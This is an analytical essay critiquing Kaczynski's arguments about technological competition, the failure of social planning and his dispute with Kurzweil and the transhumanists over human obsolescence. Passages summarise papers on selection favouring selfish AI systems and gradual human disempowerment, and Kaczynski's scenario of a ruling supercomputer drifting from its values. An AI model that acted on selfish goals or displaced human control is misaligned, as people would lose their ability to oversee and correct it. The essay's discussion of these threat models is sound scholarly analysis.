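Nations have nothing like the genes that a body's cells share, so a body is a poor model for world government, and Kaczynski is right to resist the comparison. Machines might be more like cells. Copies of one program could share the same goals and might be able to inspect one another's code, though they could still become rivals if different owners gave them different tasks. Whether machines would split into factions would depend on how people built them, so Kaczynski can't settle the question by appealing to self-propagating systems in general.

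Skrbina suggested another test of the theory, an isolated island without people, which is a small closed world like the Earth. Kaczynski replied in an appendix that he didn't know enough island biology to discuss this properly, but noted that smaller islands have fewer species.

He also uses the theory to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no radio signals from other civilisations. If competition destroys every advanced society, none of them broadcasts for long. The silence is weak evidence for the theory, because such civilisations may be rare. Kaczynski himself thinks the estimate that there should be billions of them is wildly overoptimistic.

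### Can anyone steer a society?

In the first chapter of the book, Kaczynski argues that nobody can rationally control how a society develops, so people cannot do by planning what evolution did by trial and error. Much of the chapter lists plans that went wrong. Prohibition cut drinking in the United States but enriched organised crime. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme spread nuclear technology for peaceful use, and Iran was one of the countries that received it.

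He also borrows an argument from chaos theory. The rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = *Ax*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ) generates a sequence from a starting number *x*₀ between 0 and 1. When *A* is 3.7, tiny errors in *x*₀ grow exponentially, so each extra decimal place of accuracy lets one predict only about six or seven more steps. Kaczynski thinks any modern society must contain some chaotic parts that can affect the whole. He says better computers won't make society predictable, because they are part of it and make it more complex as they improve.

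Kaczynski considers whether leaders could steer a society with frequent small corrections, as a driver can steer a car down a rough hillside without predicting its whole path. He replies that people disagree about where to go and that leaders have much less power than they seem to. President Franklin Roosevelt, for example, complained that changing the Navy was like punching a feather bed. Kaczynski also argues that self-propagating systems would get round whatever controls the leaders set up.

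Kaczynski thinks nearly all of this would still apply if machines replaced people. In an appendix, he imagines putting a supercomputer with fixed values in charge. He argues that someone would still have to choose the values and give the computer absolute power. Values precise enough to decide every case would lead to some terrible decisions, and if the values were vague, the computer could drift away from them. He also dismisses the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to ensure that AI would be friendly to humans. He expects rival groups to develop the technology purely to gain an advantage.

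This reasoning is persuasive against a detailed plan for the whole of society, but much less so against efforts to prevent one particular disaster. To protect the ozone layer, governments had to find out which gases were damaging it and replace them, but they didn't have to predict the future of civilisation.

John Jacobi, a former correspondent whom Kaczynski had renounced, raised a different problem in his *Review: Anti-Tech Revolution*. He accepted the book's first two chapters and called the case against rational control "irrefutable". But the rest advises readers on organising a revolution, and Jacobi pointed out that a revolutionary movement is also a complex system, so by the same argument nobody can plan its course. He added that the groups Kaczynski had influenced were already developing in ways none of them had planned.

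Kaczynski partly answers this by saying in the first chapter that people can usually predict failure more confidently than success, and by warning in the preface that the social sciences offer no precise rules. Destroying a system is also a more limited aim than steering one. But his claim that ending the system now would save a great deal depends on predicting what would follow, which by his own argument nobody can safely do. The survivors would also compete, and any group that rebuilt industry would have an enormous advantage over the rest. In the manifesto he said there was no use worrying about this, since nobody can predict or control events 500 or 1,000 years ahead.

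Two papers on AI also argue from competition but draw very different conclusions. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that rivalry between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that take over human roles, and that selection would tend to make these systems selfish. He proposed giving them better motives, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI replaces these, people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. They recommended measuring that influence and finding ways to protect it. Arguments from competition are common, so the resemblance doesn't show that either paper drew on Kaczynski. Neither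 paper treats disaster as certain, which leaves room for remedies short of destroying industry. Kaczynski can rule out those remedies only if competition defeats all of them, which he hasn't shown.

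## Why did he think transhumanists would not get the future they expect?

Kaczynski expected the technological system to destroy itself, but in the last part of the same chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* he supposes that it survives indefinitely. He argues that even then, the people who most look forward to this future wouldn't get what they want from it. He calls them "techies", people who treat highly speculative ideas about technology as near certainties and expect a kind of utopia within a few decades. They include the transhumanists, who want technology to free people from ageing and death.

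The Anarchist Library has put this part online separately as Kaczynski (2016), *The techies' wet-dreams*. The reprint carries the date of the first edition, but its notes cite newspapers from 2017 and mention January 2018, so the text comes from the second edition of 2020. The two editions differ little in this part, but Kaczynski added the word "transhumanists" in the second, mainly to say which techies hope to merge with machines.

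### What Kurzweil expects

Kaczynski's main target is Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil argues that progress is exponential because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and then to design better machines, which will design better ones, and so on. By 2045, he thinks, people will have multiplied their own intelligence enormously by merging with the machines, an event he calls the Singularity. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) collects these predictions in the chapter "Machines of Loving Grace", along with Kurzweil's prediction that people alive at that point will "live as long as we want". Kurzweil also expects human intelligence to spread through all the matter in the universe within centuries. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps to roughly the same timetable, according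 to Penguin's summary.

Kaczynski finds three routes to immortality in the techies' writings:

1. Doctors preserve the human body indefinitely, much as it is today.
2. People merge with machines, and the hybrids survive indefinitely.
3. Engineers "upload" minds from brains into computers or robots, where they live for ever.

Kaczynski accepts most of the transhumanists' technical claims, including that it will become possible to keep a human body or a human-machine hybrid alive indefinitely. But he seriously doubts that anyone will copy a brain accurately enough to produce a working duplicate. This doesn't contradict his 2005 argument about copying the brain, because building a machine that thinks is easier than reproducing one particular person. For the sake of argument, he grants that all three are possible and asks who would provide the resources to keep these people going.

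### Would anyone keep useless people alive?

Kaczynski accuses the techies of assuming that whatever is desirable will happen once it is feasible. He says it is already feasible to give everyone in the world food, shelter, safety and decent medical care, but nobody does because governments and companies are competing for power and help people mainly when they gain by it. He finds it absurd to expect them to keep seven billion people alive forever. At most they would do it for a small elite, and he suspects that many techies know this but think it unwise to tell the public.

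This is a fair warning, but some benefits spread widely once they become cheap. Health workers eradicated smallpox by 1980, and even poor countries now vaccinate most of their children. Kaczynski allows for exceptions in a note, but calls them "relatively insignificant" and adds that many apparently kind acts are in the organisation's interest. With these two qualifications, it is hard to think of a good deed that would count as evidence against his claim.

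The techies assume that they will belong to the elite, but Kaczynski thinks even the elite will survive only while they are useful. People will have to provide more benefit for their cost than any machine. They are expensive because they need food, housing, education, entertainment and medical care, and they spend much of their time asleep. Once machines do better, he argues, natural selection will favour organisations that get rid of people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion.

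Kaczynski's test is stricter than it needs to be. An employer who can have both a worker and a machine gains from keeping the worker as long as the worker's output is worth more than the worker costs to keep, even if the machine produces more per dollar. His conclusion follows only if machines push the value of that output below the cost of keeping the worker, which could happen. If a worker needs $20,000 a year to live, and anyone can buy as many machines as they like to do the same job for $5,000, the work will soon be worth about $5,000. But while chips and electricity are scarce, their owners will use machines where they add the most value, and people may still earn a living doing other work.

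Kaczynski considers the objection that societies already look after many people who are of no economic use to them, such as the old, people with severe disabilities and criminals serving life sentences. He answers that organisations still need most people, and that this useful majority would be offended by cruelty to the rest, because humans evolved compassion in hunting bands that did better when their members helped one another. More importantly, he argues, workers would bitterly resent an organisation that they expected to throw them out when they grew old. If nobody is useful, organisations no longer have these reasons to look after people.

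This explanation is plausible, and it means that today's pensions are weak evidence about a world in which no one needs workers. But Kaczynski also claims that the change has begun, and his evidence for this is poor. He cites news reports, mostly from 2011 to 2017, of cuts to pensions and benefits and of rising poverty in the United States. The official American poverty rate fell from 15.1% in 2010 to 10.5% in 2019. He noted in the second edition that household incomes had risen, but attributed this to the economic cycle. The cuts he cites look more like after-effects of the financial crisis than a response to machines.

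### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil had already proposed merging with technology as a solution in the 1999 book that reprinted part of the manifesto. He noted that the number of American jobs had grown from 12 million in 1870 to 126 million in 1998, and that the new jobs needed more education. He thought the skills required would eventually exceed what any human could learn, and that people could keep pace only through this merger. He put it more cheerfully in 2024, in a statement quoted in EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024): "Computers aren't in competition with us. They're an extension of us."

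Kaczynski replies that a hybrid will keep its human part only as long as that part is useful enough to justify maintaining it. When an artificial component can do the same job more efficiently, the hybrid will replace the human one or lose out to rivals that have done so. Chess somewhat supports this. For several years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters. The programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing.

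Kurzweil's remark about extensions is true of the person who owns the computer but not necessarily of an employee who uses one, because the employer may find that the computer works just as well without the employee. Kaczynski's argument survives Kurzweil's reply only if hybrids have to compete with pure machines for something they need, and if there is no kind of work in which the human part is useful enough to justify maintaining it. The first condition seems likely if organisations remain as competitive as Kaczynski thinks. The second is a guess about technology that nobody has built.

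He also expects any human part that remains to lose its human qualities. Organisations will have no use for love, compassion, ethics, a sense of beauty or the desire for freedom, so hybrids and uploaded minds will have to replace these with other motives. By contrast, *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as predicting that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music, with more of everything "that we value in humans".

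Kaczynski's own account of compassion raises a problem for his argument. If bands of hunters did better when they cared about one another, groups of hybrids might too, and selection would then preserve compassion or something close to it. He needs to show that engineers could produce the same cooperation without compassion and with fewer resources. He may be right, since ants cooperate well without anything like human compassion, but he doesn't argue the point.

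Kaczynski and Kurzweil agree on a good deal. Kurzweil writes that the non-biological part of human intelligence will "predominate", and Kaczynski notes that he seems to accept that the biological part will eventually disappear. Kurzweil thinks a person can survive this if the replacement is gradual, while Kaczynski says the result would have nothing in common with today's human minds. They disagree mostly about what counts as survival, so a techie who would be glad to become something quite different can accept nearly everything in this part of Kaczynski's argument.

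### Would a hybrid live for a thousand years?

Kaczynski also argues that hybrids, uploads and machines will all compete with one another, and he expects nearly all of them to lose. He compares them to species, of which about 99.9% have died out.

A techie might still be happy with the comparison, since a typical species lasts a million years or more. Kaczynski answers that extinctions speed up when the environment changes fast, and that the techies themselves predict explosive change. The faster progress goes, the sooner each survivor becomes obsolete. He admits in a note that he has no explicit authority for the claim about extinctions and calls it "just common sense", though it does fit the great extinctions of the past. But unlike a species, hybrids could presumably redesign themselves when they fell behind, although they would become less and less like the people they once were.

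Kurzweil expects "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. His 2024 book predicts this for about 2030 and suggests that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). He does not quite promise immortality. When it was suggested on the radio programme Science Friday that he had imagined people living for ever, he answered, "That's not exactly what I'm saying."

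If a person's risk of dying is *h* each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. To have an even chance of living another thousand years, a person would need a risk of about 0.07% a year, close to the present American rate of fatal accidents. So if medicine removed every other cause of death, many people might live that long. But if competition added a risk of only 1% a year, half of them would be dead in about 70 years. Even without a violent struggle, then, a small risk that never goes away would be enough to shorten these lives as Kaczynski predicts. He gives no estimate of that risk, and anyone who could live apart from the competition, on savings for example, might largely avoid it.

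### What kind of intelligence, and who would pay for it?

Kaczynski didn't think his argument required machines as clever as Kurzweil predicted. To make people superfluous, he says, machines need only outperform them at the technical decisions that help the dominant organisations survive and grow in the short term. They don't have to understand art or literature, show tact, or hold an ordinary conversation, because those skills "will have no application if humans are to be eliminated anyway".

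That reasoning is circular. Until people are gone, companies have to sell to them and governments have to persuade them, so an organisation will want machines that are good with people. A company whose computers made every decision would also still need people for physical work, such as laying cables and repairing roofs, until robots could do it.

Events have also differed from what he imagined, as engineers achieved fluent conversation early. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character. At that date such models still couldn't reliably do a full day's skilled work. Kaczynski said only that machines wouldn't need conversation, so this doesn't refute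 him. But he treated technical skill and conversation as separate abilities, and developers now get both from the same model.

This also bears on his doubts about strong AI, Kurzweil's term for artificial general intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. In a note in both editions, Kaczynski says he has little doubt that people could build it with enough resources and time. But he seriously doubts that the world's leading organisations "will ever have any need for strong AI", and they may not pay for it if they don't need it. He had been less sceptical in his 2005 letters.

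The spending since then makes the doubt look mistaken. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). The total consists of $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, some spread over decades. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it had been a year earlier.

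Not all of this is for AI. Meta's total includes consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. Data centres also run today's chatbots and ordinary online services, so owning one doesn't show that a company wants machines cleverer than people. Alphabet and Meta are both now spending more cash than they bring in, so investors may lose patience before anyone builds strong AI. But the companies clearly have a motive. One general model can write software, answer customers and analyse data, so even a firm that wants only those skills has reason to pay for general intelligence.

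Kaczynski's own theory of competition for short-term advantage should have led him to expect organisations to pay for strong AI. His mistake doesn't help the techies, because the usefulness argument becomes stronger if organisations do pay for it.

### Is it a religion?

After arguing that the techies' hopes are baseless, Kaczynski asks why they hold them. He concludes that their belief is a religious phenomenon, which he names "Technianity". He compares the Singularity to Judgment Day in Christianity and the Revolution in Marxism, and the utopia that follows to the Kingdom of God and the workers' paradise. In this comparison the techies are the elect, and like the Christian elect they expect eternal life, which Marxism doesn't offer. He admits that they have no common doctrine, but says the same was true of the early Christians. Because such movements tend to arise in times of crisis, he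 suspects that the techies are anxious about the future of technological society and have made up a myth to escape their fears.

Kurzweil had already said that he did not arrive at his views by looking for an alternative to ordinary faith, and Kaczynski answers that St Paul wasn't looking for a new faith either.

The parallels with Christianity are real, and Becker's chapter gives a more personal motive. Kurzweil's father died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, and he has kept fifty boxes of his father's things so that an AI can one day recreate him. This may well explain why he wants the Singularity to come, but he could still be right about it, just as doctors who wanted to end smallpox were right to think they could. A strong wish is a good reason to check someone's forecasts more carefully. Anyone can check Kurzweil's, and his record is better evidence of whether he is right than the resemblance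 to Christianity is. He predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, and it can't.

Kaczynski's own beliefs follow a similar pattern. He describes a corrupt order, a coming catastrophe and a freer life for those who survive it. He would not have accepted this resemblance as a reason to dismiss his beliefs.

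### Owners and voters

Kaczynski writes about organisations as though they kept people the way a farmer keeps animals. But people own companies, elect governments and make laws. A retired shareholder receives dividends without working, and a company can't simply stop paying its owners because a machine would be more useful. Legislators could also give everyone a share. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, regardless of how useful they are. Kaczynski doesn't discuss ownership in this part of the book.

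His general theory suggests that a country supporting millions of idle people has less to invest and will fall behind one that doesn't. How far behind depends on how much of its output those people take. Suppose that supporting them takes half of output today, and that machines then multiply output a hundredfold while the cost stays the same. Their share falls to 0.5%. If a rival that supports no idle people invests everything and grows at 10% a year, a country that supports them and invests the other 99.5% grows at 9.95%, and after a century it is less than 5% behind. Kaczynski borrows Kurzweil's prediction of explosive growth to argue that lives will be short, but such growth would make people very cheap to support. This would change if machines needed the same land and energy as people, because the cost of supporting people would then rise with output.

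It is harder to say whether people could enforce their claims once nobody needed their work. Governments funded by oil offer a partial test, since they depend less on their citizens' labour and taxes. Norway was a long-established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has saved much of the oil money in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when companies found large fields in the 1990s, and its ruling family became very rich while most of the population stayed poor. Kaczynski is right that rulers often neglect people they don't need, but Norway's example suggests that this isn't inevitable where voters already have firm control over the government.

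Both countries still need human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. The robot armies and police that Kaczynski described to Skrbina in 2005 would remove that check. His case against the techies is much stronger if those robots arrive before people have secured a legal claim, one they can still enforce, on what the machines produce.
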